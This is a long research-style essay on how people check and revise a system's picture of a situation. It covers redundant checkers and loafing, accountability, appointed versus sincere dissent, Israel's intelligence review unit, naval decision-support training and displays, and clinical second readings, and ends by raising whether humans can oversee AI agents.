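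People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 participants searched images of circuit boards for defects, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects late in the task. People working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched nearly the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. Those working after the robot apparently looked at the defects without taking them in, so a log showing that a checker opened an item is not good evidence that she checked it.

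Adding still more people can make matters worse. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the false missile warnings, argued this in a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites. The table below is a version of his calculation in which one person catches 90 percent of false pictures and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points.

| Number of checkers | Each one catches | False pictures that pass all of them | The same, if nobody reduced their effort |
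|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 60% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 9.2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 30% | 16.8% | 0.001% |

The 15-point figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how effort falls in real crews of four or five. But the calculation shows why an organisation that requires another signature after each accident may end up with less protection than it started with.

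### Answering for accuracy

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* also found a way to reduce loafing. Some participants with partners expected to receive feedback on their own performance after the experiment. Each of them checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. Their teams did better than individuals, so a second checker became useful when partners expected their results to be assessed separately.

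The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. In another experiment from Skitka's group, published in 2000, students flew the same kind of simulated aircraft. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Those who expected to justify how quickly they responded, or how well they tracked a target, had a reason to work harder on those tasks but did not make fewer automation errors.

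*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment with a similar result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of the airline pilots they studied that they would have to account for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it could mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. The instructions probably added little because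 airline pilots already answer for their decisions every day.

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability works best at making people self-critical when they learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. People also tend to agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, as a re-assessor does when she reports to the commander whose picture she is checking.

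Lerner and Tetlock also favoured judging people by how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out. But in a later forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Over ten months, those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered only for their method, and the gap grew. Those who answered for their method did, however, share more useful knowledge with others.

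Forecasting tournaments are well suited to holding people accountable for results because forecasters make many predictions and soon learn which were right. A re-assessor may see only one false picture in several years, so superiors who judge her by that case are judging mostly luck and are open to outcome bias. If they count only the false pictures she misses, she can protect herself by objecting to everything. They would have to score her on the true pictures too, and planting some false ones would give them a larger sample.

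Accountability to superiors can also discourage learning. Experiments with novice pilots in simulators and an analysis of incident reports to NASA suggest that pilots who answer to their organisation think less about what they could have done differently in a near miss. This is a drawback in a role that depends on people admitting that they were fooled.

### Appointed and sincere dissent

A checker may agree with the system's picture of the situation, but a *devil's advocate* must argue against it, whatever she believes. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on this technique found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

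Many of these experiments compared devil's advocacy with an "expert" approach, in which people receive one recommendation and nobody challenges it. They also tested *dialectical inquiry*, in which a second person builds a complete rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research found both techniques better than the expert approach. The participants mostly worked on business cases, which did not require them to revise their picture of a situation as it changed.

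Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation an injured person should get and exchanged arguments by computer with three others, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some sessions the third, person B, argued for a high sum. The researchers told participants either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

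Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to list thoughts supporting their original view, whereas sincere dissent led people to think more about both sides. Since the arguments were identical, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

The participants may have suspected that the devil's advocate secretly agreed with them. To address this possibility, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew held the assigned view, one they knew opposed it, and one whose view they didn't know. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three. So assigning the role seems to weaken a dissenter's influence even when everyone knows that she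 believes what she is arguing.

Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who believes something different stimulates others to think, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is playing a part. Another reason is that people who disagree with a group usually face consequences, and an appointed critic's colleagues know that hers are milder.

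Listeners also have a statistical reason to react differently to a sincere dissenter and an appointed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere colleague objects to 60 percent of false pictures of the situation and 5 percent of true ones. Her objection multiplies the odds that the picture is false by 12, even before she gives her reasons. A devil's advocate whose job is to object to every picture leaves the odds unchanged by objecting, so listeners are right to wait for the evidence.

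Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no challenge, while Nemeth compared one with a real opponent. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made both comparisons in an experiment with about 200 managers and employees. Groups whose members already agreed looked mainly for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, and genuine disagreement reduced it more.

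An organisation can appoint a devil's advocate at any time, but it can have a sincere dissenter only if somebody disagrees. It can make disagreement more likely by choosing people with different backgrounds and asking for their opinions before the discussion starts. A dissenter can help a group decide well even when the dissenter is wrong. In an experiment with 135 groups of three, each member held different information about four job candidates, and a group could find the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best one more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate, mainly because they discussed the choice more intensively.

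Disagreement has a worse record outside the laboratory. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams and found that those with more disagreement about their tasks performed worse, especially on complex tasks. This may be partly because struggling teams have more to argue about. Disagreement about the work did less harm where it was not linked to personal conflict, so a permanent critic whom colleagues come to dislike could damage a team in ways that would not show up in a one-hour experiment.

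### Competing hypotheses on paper

A critic can also use a written method that does not depend on her personality. The best known in intelligence work is *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It is close to a written version of the re-assessment cycle. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

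A 2009 US government manual describes analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as highly effective for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence for this. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) wrote that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation. They discuss an early test, run in 2004 at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

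Later tests also found little benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work in their own way on a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Members of the same research group also found that analysts using ACH gave slightly less accurate probability estimates than those not using it. Martha Whitesmith tested whether ACH stopped people from giving too much weight to evidence because of when it arrived, as happens in a garden-path problem. She found no significant effect on this or on confirmation bias.

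A systematic review by the intelligence scholar Stephen Coulthart was more favourable. Based on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, it found moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A more recent review reached the same conclusion about the last two but found no empirical support for ACH. The reviews differ partly over what counts as evidence. Research showing that one component of ACH helps, such as considering alternatives, does not show that the whole procedure does.

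Coulthart also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The pipeline case shows why weighing could matter. Suppose the operator has three weak signs against a leak, each 0.8 times as likely with a leak as with a failed transmitter, and a disagreement between the flow meters that is 16 times as likely with a leak. If she counts the marks against each explanation, "leak" has three and "transmitter fault" has one, so she keeps the wrong picture. Multiplying the ratios would show her that the evidence favours a leak by about 8 to 1. Heuer did tell analysts to consider how much each item helps distinguish between the hypotheses, but an analyst who fills in the grid and only counts the marks skips that step.

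The tests that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) failed scored only the analysts' own answers, so they don't show whether ACH helps a re-assessor by leaving a record she can inspect. She can see from the record which explanation the analyst left out, or that four rows of evidence came from one source.

### Israel's review unit

Israel probably has the longest-running official experiment in appointed dissent. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Officers explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. In the first week of October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior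 did not pass them on. On 5 October, military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, called for more diversity in intelligence assessment, and Israel's military intelligence directorate then set up a small review department. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". In a 2007 paper, Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described how the department worked. It criticised the analysts' work and wrote papers that argued for opposing conclusions. It also examined drastic changes that nobody else considered likely. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and its papers went directly to the head of the directorate and to the main decision makers.

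This design avoids several weaknesses of the shift technical advisor role in American nuclear plants. The officers had standing and a definite task, and they could bypass the people they criticised.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas invaded southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, concluded that intelligence officers had misread Hamas for years. They believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, and expected at most a limited raid.

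According to Israeli news reports since the attack, the head of the review department sent written warnings to commanders and political leaders in the weeks before it. He reportedly disputed the belief that Hamas was deterred and warned that it might start a confrontation. The warnings are classified, so it is hard to judge how specific they were. A warning about Hamas's intentions could have been correct without indicating where, when or on what scale it would attack.

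The better-documented warning came from outside the department. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass invasion more than a year earlier, and that officers had judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. She defended her warning and colleagues supported her, but the assessment did not change.

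So both sincere and appointed dissent failed, which one would not expect from Nemeth's experiments alone. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

- **Shared evidence.** The review department mostly reread what other parts of the directorate had collected. *The New York Times* also reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios in 2022 because it considered this a waste of effort. No critic could cite conversations that nobody had recorded.
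- **Expected dissent.** Leaders knew that the department existed to disagree. If it regularly contested the accepted view, one more paper gave them little reason to act.
- **No power to act.** The department could write to a general, but it could not move troops to the border or order a new effort to collect intelligence.
- **An assessment that suited policy.** Israel's government had based its approach to Gaza on keeping Hamas deterred and contained, and the army was giving more attention to Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank. Accepting the warning would have meant changing much more than a paragraph in an intelligence summary.

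The army's inquiry best supports the last explanation, because it describes a belief that people at every level had shared for years. The second explanation is the hardest to test. An outsider would need to read every paper the department had written since the 1970s and judge whether the assessment each one challenged was right. If most of those assessments were correct, leaders had a defensible reason to discount the department in September 2023. The review would also find any cases where a paper changed an assessment and prevented a mistake, which would never make the news.

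### What an appointment adds

On the *Vincennes*, assigning someone to check spoken reports against the altitude readout would have supplied almost everything that was missing. That person would not have needed to be a sincere dissenter, because anyone who doubted them could have looked at the readout. In a case like this, assigning the check gives someone time to look and a duty to speak, and prevents two people from each assuming the other is doing it.

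The review department had a harder job because it was contesting what Hamas intended, which no instrument measures. When evidence supports two interpretations, people choose between them partly by whom they believe, which puts an appointed critic at a disadvantage. She also can't supply evidence the organisation no longer collects, or make a commander accept the consequences of acting on her view.

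An appointed critic might do more good by looking for colleagues who already disagree than by composing objections herself. Siman-Tov in 1973 and the Unit 8200 analyst in 2023 both worked closely with raw intelligence and reached their conclusions unprompted. A review officer with the right to take a dissenting paper to the leadership, under its author's name, would have got Siman-Tov's warning past his superior. The analyst's warning had already reached a colonel, so it needed something more, such as an order to find out whether Hamas could carry out the attack plan.

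## Which training, displays and procedures help people to revise the picture?

Someone with the time and the duty to check a picture of the situation also needs a method for checking it. After an Iraqi jet hit the *Stark* and the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the US Navy spent about nine years looking for one through a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a new display for ships' combat centres and developed several kinds of training, mainly for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf.

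### Errors in a simulated combat centre

The researchers first recorded the errors that teams made with the existing equipment. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes ten sessions in a mock-up of an Aegis combat centre, where teams dealt with simulated aircraft and ships of uncertain intent in the Persian Gulf. Expert observers noted 148 errors. The largest group was loss of the tactical picture, with 33 cases. In another 21, the team did not act on something a member had reported.

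Crew members also confused track numbers, in one scenario repeatedly giving a neutral aircraft's number when they meant a hostile one. Teams rarely did anything to make an aircraft reveal its intentions. Only one team tried changing the ship's course to see whether an aircraft would turn to follow it, as an attacker probably would and a passing aircraft would not.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, attributed many such errors to memory load. An officer needed about a dozen kinds of information to judge one aircraft. To see that it was descending, he had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with its current altitude, while doing the same for three or four others. In the simulator, officers sometimes remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or the reverse. Some kept their first assessment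 of a threat for a whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

### Evidence for and against on one screen

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a display that kept track of information for officers and left the judgement to them. One part plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so that an officer could see a climb without calculating it. Another showed which responses were due and when.

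The part most relevant to re-assessment was a panel called "basis for assessment". The officer selected a track and one of three assessments (threat, non-threat or unknown). The panel then listed the evidence for that assessment, the evidence against it, what was missing, and what he would have to assume to accept it. For instance, if he had to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon, he could send a friendly aircraft to look.

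Eight experienced teams tested an earlier version. Each team played two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added, in a balanced order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

At set points, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not towards the end. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, but they warned aircraft and aimed fire-control radar at them about as often as before. They exchanged less routine sensor information by voice, presumably because they could read it for themselves.

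These are real gains in noticing what matters, but the researchers did not test whether teams would revise a false identification. They also lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately. The officers looked most at the summary of the track, the plot of its history and the list of responses, so those parts may have produced most of the benefit. But they rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, and thought it helped when data conflicted and they had time to read it.

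The panel lists the data that the system used for its own assessment, so if an operator enters a false radio identification, the panel will present it as evidence. No trial of the panel's layout would reveal this limit. The panel can show that the identification conflicts with the aircraft's height, but the officer still has to find out which of the two is wrong.

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith allowed only 45 minutes for a computer tutorial on the display. They planned to compare eight teams that had both the display and training with eight that had neither. To see the effect of the display alone, they also planned to compare the teamwork of both groups with that of five pilot teams that had used the display without the training.

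### Four steps for questioning a track

Marvin Cohen had argued that decision aids should improve on the strategies people already use, and he applied the same idea to training. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) studied interviews with naval officers about nine real incidents in which they had to decide whether to fire on an unidentified contact. They compared experienced with less experienced officers and turned the differences into four steps: build a story, test it, evaluate it and plan for being wrong.

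One of the incidents, in the Gulf of Sidra off Libya, shows how the steps work. An aircraft appeared on radar at close range, heading for the ship at a speed that suggested a military plane. It did not answer a radio warning, and after two miles it began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack.

He first built a *story* of what must have happened, what should be happening now and what should come next if the aircraft was hostile. Libya had a motive because it claimed the gulf as its own waters. The pilot could have taken off from a Libyan base, stayed low and turned straight towards the ship to catch it unprepared.

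Then he *tested* the story against what he could see. An attacker should have kept coming, but this aircraft was circling and sending out no radar signals. The officer did not drop the idea at once, because in a confusing situation even the true explanation may seem to conflict with some of the facts. He looked for a way to fit the facts to the story and came up with a broken radar, which would have kept the pilot from aiming.

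The captain's next step was to *evaluate* what the story now required him to believe. A pilot with a broken radar would be unlikely to circle in full view of the ship he meant to attack. The captain therefore tried a new story in which the aircraft was friendly. Perhaps its radio had failed and the pilot was flying the triangular pattern that identified a returning friendly plane. But the track did not look much like a triangle.

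| | Hostile aircraft | Friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Why it did not answer | An attacker would not reply | Its radio had failed |
| Why it circled | Its radar had failed and it could not aim | It was trying to fly the recognition pattern |
| What still fitted badly | Circling in full view with no working radar | A very poor triangle |

The captain found it easier to believe that the aircraft was flying a triangle badly, and he correctly judged it friendly. But he kept watching it and got weapons ready in case he was wrong.

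A calculation with invented numbers shows why the last step mattered. Suppose a hostile aircraft has a 2 percent chance of a failed radar, and a pilot whose radar has failed has a 5 percent chance of circling in view. The probability of seeing this behaviour from a hostile aircraft is then 0.1 percent. Suppose a friendly aircraft has a 2 percent chance of a failed radio, and its pilot then has a 30 percent chance of flying the pattern so badly. The probability for a friendly aircraft is then 0.6 percent, six times as high. But if the captain had started with odds of 3 to 1 that the aircraft was hostile, they would fall only to 1 to 2. He would be right to think it was more likely friendly, but would still face a one-in-three chance of an attack.

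Cohen and colleagues would not have asked the officer to do this calculation. They object that a figure such as "70 percent hostile" is an average that nobody can picture or plan for, and that averaging hides conflicts that might expose a false assumption. That is a good reason not to begin with a number, but judging which story depends on less plausible assumptions is still an informal comparison of probabilities. The officer can get it wrong by forgetting how likely each story was at the start.

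### Imagining that the assessment is wrong

Testing a story can look a lot like fixation. The officer who supposed that the radar had broken was explaining away evidence, as the nuclear crews at Halden did when they blamed radiation from another generator. The training is meant to make this safer by having officers notice each assumption they add. Cohen and colleagues compare adding assumptions to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. They do not say how many assumptions are too many, so an officer can still convince himself of a bad story.

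The trainers used an imaginary crystal ball that is never wrong to help officers find hidden assumptions. The officer imagines that the ball has shown his conclusion to be false although all his observations are true, and he has to explain how that could be. When he finds an explanation, the instructor can rule it out and ask for another.

An officer in another incident reasoned in much the same way. A slow, low aircraft was approaching a US cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer identification signals. Everything except its speed suggested an attack, so he tried to explain the speed:

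1. It might be searching for the ship by eye. But then it would not be flying in a straight line.
2. It might already know where the ship was. But it was not heading directly for it.
3. It might be searching with radar. But it was not transmitting.
4. It might intend to fire blind. He could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely.

He delayed firing and aimed his fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The aircraft immediately switched on its transponder and identified itself as friendly.

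Officers also learned what a complete story of an attack should contain: a motive, a reason to choose this target, a suitable aircraft, a way to find the ship and a way to get into firing position. Less experienced officers tended to look only at speed, height, distance and heading. For example, an aircraft that turns towards a ship may look threatening even when it is too far away to have detected the ship.

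All this takes time, so the training teaches officers to go on thinking only if they can accept the risk of waiting, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual. Experienced officers judged the available time more carefully, considering the distance at which an enemy had actually fired in the past, while others used the maximum range in the manual. The crystal ball exercise takes a few minutes in class, about as long as the captain of the *Vincennes* had. But after roughly half an hour's practice, trainees began to look for exceptions without being asked.

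### What the training changed

Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. In the first study, 40 officers at a Navy school had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, 35 officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, about half of them from other services, had two two-hour sessions, with no comparison group.

The officers played a simulated air-defence scenario before and after the training. The researchers paused it three times and asked the officers for their assessment of one track, alternative explanations, conflicting evidence and the actions they planned.

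| Measure | First study: trained officers and comparison group | Second study: after and before training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting items noticed per pause | 1.4 and 0.9 | 2.6 and 1.6 |
| Alternative assessments per pause | 3.6 and 3.3 (not significant) | 3.8 and 2.7 |
| Made a plan in case they were wrong | 13% and 6% | Not analysed |
| Agreed with the expert, scenario A | 77% and 43% | 81% and 60% |
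| Agreed with the expert, scenario B | No change | No change |

"A" means whichever of the two test scenarios showed an improvement in that study. In the second study, the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses. The officers did not lose confidence in their assessments, as one might have worried they would after being taught to doubt.

The results on accuracy are weaker than those on noticing conflicts. The right answers came from an expert, the retired officer who had written the scenarios. In the first study's scenario A, a track that might have been on a rescue mission was approaching the ship. Trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help, while untrained officers more often judged the track hostile. Training that merely made officers slower to see an attack would have produced the same improvement, and it could be fatal on a ship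 in the position of the *Stark*. To rule this out, researchers would need matched scenarios in which the reassuring explanation was false.

Another problem with the second study is that officers may have improved through practice with the simulator. Neither study reported how many officers began with a wrong assessment and then changed it. The final test came on the same day in the first study and within two weeks in the second, so nobody knows whether the skills lasted until the officers went to sea.

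Later Dutch research controlled for the effect of practice. *The effects of Critical Thinking Instruction on Training Complex Decision Making* (Helsdingen, Van den Bosch and colleagues, 2010) reports two field studies in which everyone did the same exercises but only half received instruction in critical thinking. In the first, the instruction improved decisions during training and in the test. In the second, which used a more realistic simulator, it helped specifically with kinds of problem that the participants had not practised. *Training critical thinking for tactical command* reports studies of the same design, in which participants who received the instruction gave better arguments for their assessments and made more and better contingency plans. Team members also explained their views of the situation to each other more readily.

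Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2011), in *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning*, found that prompts to think critically helped people most with new problems when they came after each task and the practice mixed different types of case. A debriefing may therefore be a better place for the crystal ball technique than the middle of an exercise. Using it there also takes up no time while an aircraft is approaching.

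The training takes little time. Johnston and colleagues estimated that all the TADMUS courses together would take about twelve and a half hours, and they fitted the main lessons on decision-making into a computer course of two and a half hours. A navy could repeat the short course every year, which would be sensible until someone measures how quickly the benefit fades.

### Judging before seeing the system's answer

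The officers in these studies formed their own first assessments. When software supplies the first assessment, a simple precaution is to have the person record her own judgement before seeing it. That way she has to look at the evidence without the system's answer in mind, and any disagreement between her judgement and the system's is on record.

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals using advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. These arrangements reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced this reliance most.

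In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer did not make them slower overall.

Answering before seeing the system's advice therefore seems to make people more independent of the system without making them better at telling when it is wrong. Research on accountability also shows that people tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it. This fits recent medical work, in which the dermatology physicians who used CORA all answered before they saw its advice but still gave up some correct answers when the advice was wrong and kept many wrong ones when it was right.

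An organisation could instead use the recorded judgement to trigger a further check. If the person and the system disagree, neither answer is accepted automatically, and someone looks for independent evidence to decide between them. Suppose that they disagree in 15 cases out of 100 and each check takes ten minutes. The checks would take two and a half hours, compared with nearly 17 hours for checking every case. But this procedure misses every case in which both make the same mistake.

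These experiments included wrong advice, so they test more than ordinary performance, but they were single studies that used separate cases. An operator who records her judgement at the start of an incident has judged only the early evidence, which is the misleading part of a garden-path problem. She would need to record a new judgement as the situation changed, which would add much more work.

### Software that criticises a person's conclusion

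A system can also let the person reach a conclusion first, then comment on her reasoning. Irandoust and Boury-Brisset call such software *critiquing systems* in *Supporting Critical Thinking with Critiquing Systems in Military C2 Environments*. They proposed it for training officers, with some critiques drawn from military doctrine and others from past cases.

The best-known test comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to identify a patient's antibodies. She mixes the patient's serum with red cells from several donors and sees which samples react. If a cell carries an antigen but does not react, she can usually rule out the matching antibody. But two antibodies together can produce a pattern that looks like that of a single, different antibody, so a plausible first answer may be wrong.

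Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues built a program that tracked the conclusions the technologist marked on the screen. It interrupted when she ruled out an antibody without good grounds, skipped a check or gave an answer that did not fit the data. In an experiment they published in 1999, 32 technologists worked on difficult cases, and half of the technologists received the program's critiques. That half made no wrong identifications in the cases that the program's knowledge fully covered, while the other half made many. The technologists who received critiques also did better in a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover.

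Smith had also worked on the flight-planning experiments, in which an early proposal from a computer changed how closely pilots examined the weather. The blood-bank program avoided this by responding only after the technologist had committed to a judgment. It also showed her where her reasoning had gone wrong, which helps someone revise a picture of the situation more than a different final answer would.

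The method works only for tasks in which software can follow a person's reasoning. A technologist crosses out antibodies one at a time on a form, but a captain may decide that an aircraft is hostile without touching a key. Someone also has to define what counts as a mistake. A software critic based on doctrine would be good at detecting a skipped identification check but bad at detecting when the doctrine itself was misleading the crew, and it might push a sceptical officer back towards the standard answer.

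Large language models can criticise conclusions without hand-written rules. In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI recommendation and an LLM that argued against it. The LLM showed some promise in helping groups follow good recommendations and reject bad ones, usually without substantially increasing their reported workload. Like any appointed devil's advocate, the LLM helps only if its reasons lead people to evidence they can check.

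The blood-bank experiment tested people on misleading cases only while the software was helping them, so it does not show whether they would reason better once the software was off.

### Showing where data come from and how old they are

Displays can make some errors easier to find by showing the source and age of each piece of information. Suppose three officers call an aircraft hostile, and the screen shows that all three reports are based on one radio signal received four minutes ago. Someone re-assessing the picture can then count the reports as one observation and ask for a new signal.

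Existing equipment gave the time of an event, but officers wanted to know how long ago it had happened, so the TADMUS designers made the new display show the age of each alert. The TADMUS experiment did not test this or any other feature separately, so it is impossible to say how much showing age helps. Navy research on such displays continued with *Air Threat Assessment*, in which Liebhaber and Feher studied how officers judge aircraft and drew up guidelines for displays to support them.

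The physicians who used the AI system CORA could see its sources but still often accepted wrong answers that the sources seemed to support. A label such as "clinical guideline" showed where a passage came from, but not whether it concerned the right disease. A display would be more useful for re-assessment if it grouped evidence by sensor or original document, so that people could see which items might be wrong for the same reason.

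A display can also show that sources disagree, or show the system's confidence at each moment. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a confidence display with pilots in a simulator who had an aid for diagnosing ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail need different responses, so following a wrong diagnosis made the situation worse, which is true in few display studies. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change over time had fewer ice-related stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But showing confidence helps only if it falls when the system is wrong, and a system can report high confidence while misreading a situation.

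Every such label also takes up space and attention. If two sensors always differ slightly, a warning of disagreement will soon become another nuisance alarm. A designer would have to decide how large a difference should trigger the warning, trading false warnings against missed errors.

### Handovers and "fresh eyes"

Someone starting a shift has to build a picture of the situation almost from nothing. This can expose an error, as it did when a newly arrived supervisor at Three Mile Island suspected a leak, but the handover can also pass the error on to the new shift.

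In a 2004 paper, Emily Patterson and colleagues described 21 handover strategies, based on observations at NASA's mission control, nuclear plants and dispatch centres for trains and ambulances. In one, the person arriving looked through recent data before talking to the person leaving. This is another way for people to judge the situation before hearing someone else's answer. It might take ten minutes a shift, but the incoming person usually needs to read the data anyway. The study was observational, so it cannot show how many mistakes the habit prevents.

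Hospitals have better evidence about handovers, though it addresses a different question. In the I-PASS method, the doctor handing over a patient gives information in a fixed order and the receiver repeats the main points. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced it, with training, in nine children's hospitals and reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23 percent, while the time spent on each handover hardly changed. They compared six months before with six months after but had no control hospitals, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

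Repeating the main points shows that the receiver has understood them, but not that they are true. If the first doctor has the wrong diagnosis, a perfect handover passes it on to the second. To prompt re-assessment, a handover would also need a question such as "What would make you change your mind about this patient?" The I-PASS study counted errors in everyday care and did not test whether receivers caught a wrong diagnosis.

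"Fresh eyes" reviews take place during a shift. In maternity units in Britain, a midwife who uses a continuous recording of a baby's heart rate during labour assesses it every hour, and a colleague then reviews the assessment. The colleague has not grown used to the recording, which matters because it can change gradually from normal to worrying, and someone who has watched it for hours may accept each small step.

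The burden of these reviews depends on staffing. If a review takes five minutes and six women need one every hour, the reviews take up half of one midwife's time. The official recommendation rests more on clinical judgement than on trials. The reviews also share some weaknesses with other second checks. A colleague who reads the first midwife's classification before looking at the trace starts with the picture she is supposed to test. Having her classify the trace first would take almost no extra time.

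Closer attention to the trace may not be enough. In the INFANT trial, published in 2017, about 47,000 women in labour had continuous monitoring, half of them with software that analysed the trace and raised alerts. Poor outcomes for the babies occurred in 0.7 percent of each group. The trial did not test a fresh-eyes review by a colleague, but it suggests that recognising an abnormal trace was only part of the problem. A reviewer may also need to ask about bleeding, infection and the progress of labour, and to make sure that someone acts.

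Scheduled second readings have stronger support in breast screening, where many European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, tested an alternative in which an AI system sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those it rated riskiest to two. According to results published in 2025, this found 29 percent more cancers than standard double reading and needed 44 percent fewer readings. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

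The trial covered real patients over several years, much longer than any of the laboratory studies. But the radiologists could see the AI's risk score and the marks it made on the riskier images, so they did not read the images independently of the AI. The AI also determined which images got a second reader. This is efficient if the AI is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, but when it confidently rates a cancer as harmless, the case that most needs a second reader does not get one. A programme could guard against this by also sending a small random sample of low-risk images to a second radiologist who cannot see the score.

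## Can people check the picture that today's AI systems give them?

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial could see both the AI's risk score and the mammogram itself. A person overseeing an AI agent often has much less direct evidence. The agent chooses which files to open, interprets what it finds and reports on its own work, so everything the overseer reads may have passed through the system they are supposed to check.

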